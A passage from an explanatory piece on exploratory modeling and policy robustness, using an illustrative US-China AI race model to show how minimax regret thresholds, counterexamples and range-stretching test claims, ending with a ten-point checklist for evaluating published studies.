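r is the prey's growth rate, b is how efficiently predators turn prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. Adding a limit on the number of prey, or on how fast predators can eat, changes much of the model's behaviour but not this result. The theorem covers ecosystems where prey growth mostly controls the predators and predator deaths mostly control the prey. Biologists have to observe a particular ecosystem to find out whether it meets these conditions.

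The same treatment works for prize-sharing. If governments race mainly for the gap between first and second prize, narrowing the gap weakens their reason to cut corners.

Corey Dethier, who also writes about climate models, attributes the problem to relying on agreement among the models rather than to the models themselves. Dethier expects other ways of using them to be more informative. One way is to look for the assumption that makes them disagree, as in the earlier comparison of the RAND race model with Tan's model.

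### Testing the defenders' replies

Exploratory modeling improves on a single model by letting critics calculate how much an analyst's choices affect the advice. A critic who thinks c cannot exceed 30 can rerun the ensemble in seconds and see the advice change. Exploratory modeling also opens an analyst's choices to challenge when someone writes them down, but a good paper with one model does the same. Abraham and colleagues, for example, listed eleven assumptions.

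Even a full list of inputs does not show which race structures were left out. An analyst who wanted to recommend accelerating could also try all six ensembles in the table above, publish only the one with c from 0 to 30, and describe it accurately, and readers could not know about the other five.

A better reply is that the method's main results are conditional, such as the result that Hold fails, in the sense used for scenario discovery, if g exceeds c. This boundary is the same in every row of the table, and only the number of futures on each side differs. Boxes found by a search are a little less stable. For example, raising the top of the range for A − B from 100 to 130 increases the density of the box "c below 10" from 78 to 83 percent.

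A conditional claim can still mislead if it leaves out the model's structural assumptions, such as how China responds. If China matches whatever the United States does, holding is better even when g exceeds c. The full claim is that accelerating is better if g exceeds c and China would not hold in return. Officials still have to judge whether both conditions are true, because the analysis cannot establish that.

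To refute the claim that a policy always works, an analyst needs only one plausible future in which it fails, not probabilities. Bankes allows for this when he writes that models which cannot predict may still be used to convince by example. For instance, a future with g = 16 and c = 10 in which China accelerates is enough to refute the claim that holding is always safe.

Counterexamples are useful against overconfident advocates. For example, a future with c = 20 and a China that would have held refutes the claim that accelerating is always safe. But counterexamples don't help officials much in choosing a policy, because all five candidates fail in some plausible future. People can also disagree about which futures are plausible.

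The most effective reply is to stretch each range until the advice changes and report where that happens. For hold and accelerate, the minimax regret result reduces to one condition. The largest regret from holding is the highest g in the ensemble. The largest regret from accelerating is the highest c minus the lowest g. Minimax regret therefore picks hold when:

highest c > highest g + lowest g

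In the running ensemble the right side is 40 + 0.5, so the advice changes when the top of the range for c passes 40.5. Instead of having to accept 50, readers only have to decide whether the shared cost could plausibly be above 40.5. If a catastrophe costs each country 360, that threshold is an added risk of about 11 percentage points. The survey medians gave at most 8 points and the moratorium game assumes 15, so they fall on either side of the threshold and this recommendation is fragile.

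Other results are less sensitive to the choice of range. If China best-responds, holding is better by 18.2 points on average, and that advantage disappears only if the top of the range for c falls to about 25.

Analysts can stretch the range of a numerical parameter, but they can't stretch a one-shot game into a race structure nobody has thought of. Stretching also still requires judgement. Almost any advice will reverse if the range is stretched far enough, so someone has to say when a value is no longer credible. That dispute is smaller and clearer than one over the whole ensemble, and it can end if the value at which the advice reverses lies outside every range that any party is willing to defend.

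The objection also doesn't justify going back to a single best estimate. Elder and colleagues show that with 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its central value. A plan that assumes every input will be near its central value is just as arbitrary and more likely to be wrong.

### Which claims survive

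| Claim about the running example | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If China best-responds, holding is better when c exceeds g | Yes | It is true for every range and spacing |
| With A − B at most 100, a shared cost above 40 keeps mutual holding stable | Yes | It is true for every x and includes its own limit |
| Minimax regret favours hold if c could exceed 40.5 | Yes, with the other ranges stated | Readers can judge the switching point themselves |
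| Holding can fail | Yes, but it settles little | Accelerating can fail too |
| Hold avoids failure in 75 percent of futures | No | The figure runs from 43 to 90 percent in the table above |
| Holding is the robust choice | No | It names no criterion, range or response rule |
| Prize-sharing is probably right because several models favour it | No | The models share the assumption that produces the result |

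The claims that fail are the most likely to appear in a press release, because a percentage and the word "robust" are easier to quote than a condition.

### What to check in a published study

*Validation of exploratory modeling* asks researchers to defend their strategy instead of their models, and a reader can turn that into specific demands.

1. Look for a list of the race structures and policies that the team considered and left out, with reasons.
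2. Check that each end of each range has a source, and that the source measured the same quantity.
3. Find out whether the team tried a different spacing and allowed related inputs to move together.
4. Ask for evidence that officials set the thresholds and criterion before the first run, and for a record of every ensemble the team tried.
5. See whether the rival can react to the policy, and whether the results appear separately for each structure and response rule.
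6. For every recommendation, look for the value at which it would change and for the result under a second criterion.
7. Check how many failures the scenario search could not describe.
8. Ask for an explanation of the main result that someone could test without the model. Security specialists, for example, could investigate whether a rival would be able to copy a breakthrough.
9. Look for a plain account of what no run included.
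10. Make sure the code and the results of individual runs are available, so that people with other beliefs can reweight them.

The running example would fail the second check, because its ranges are illustrative. It would also do badly on the first, because its ensemble varies only three inputs of one small model. Its percentages are useful for learning the method but should not appear in a briefing on China.
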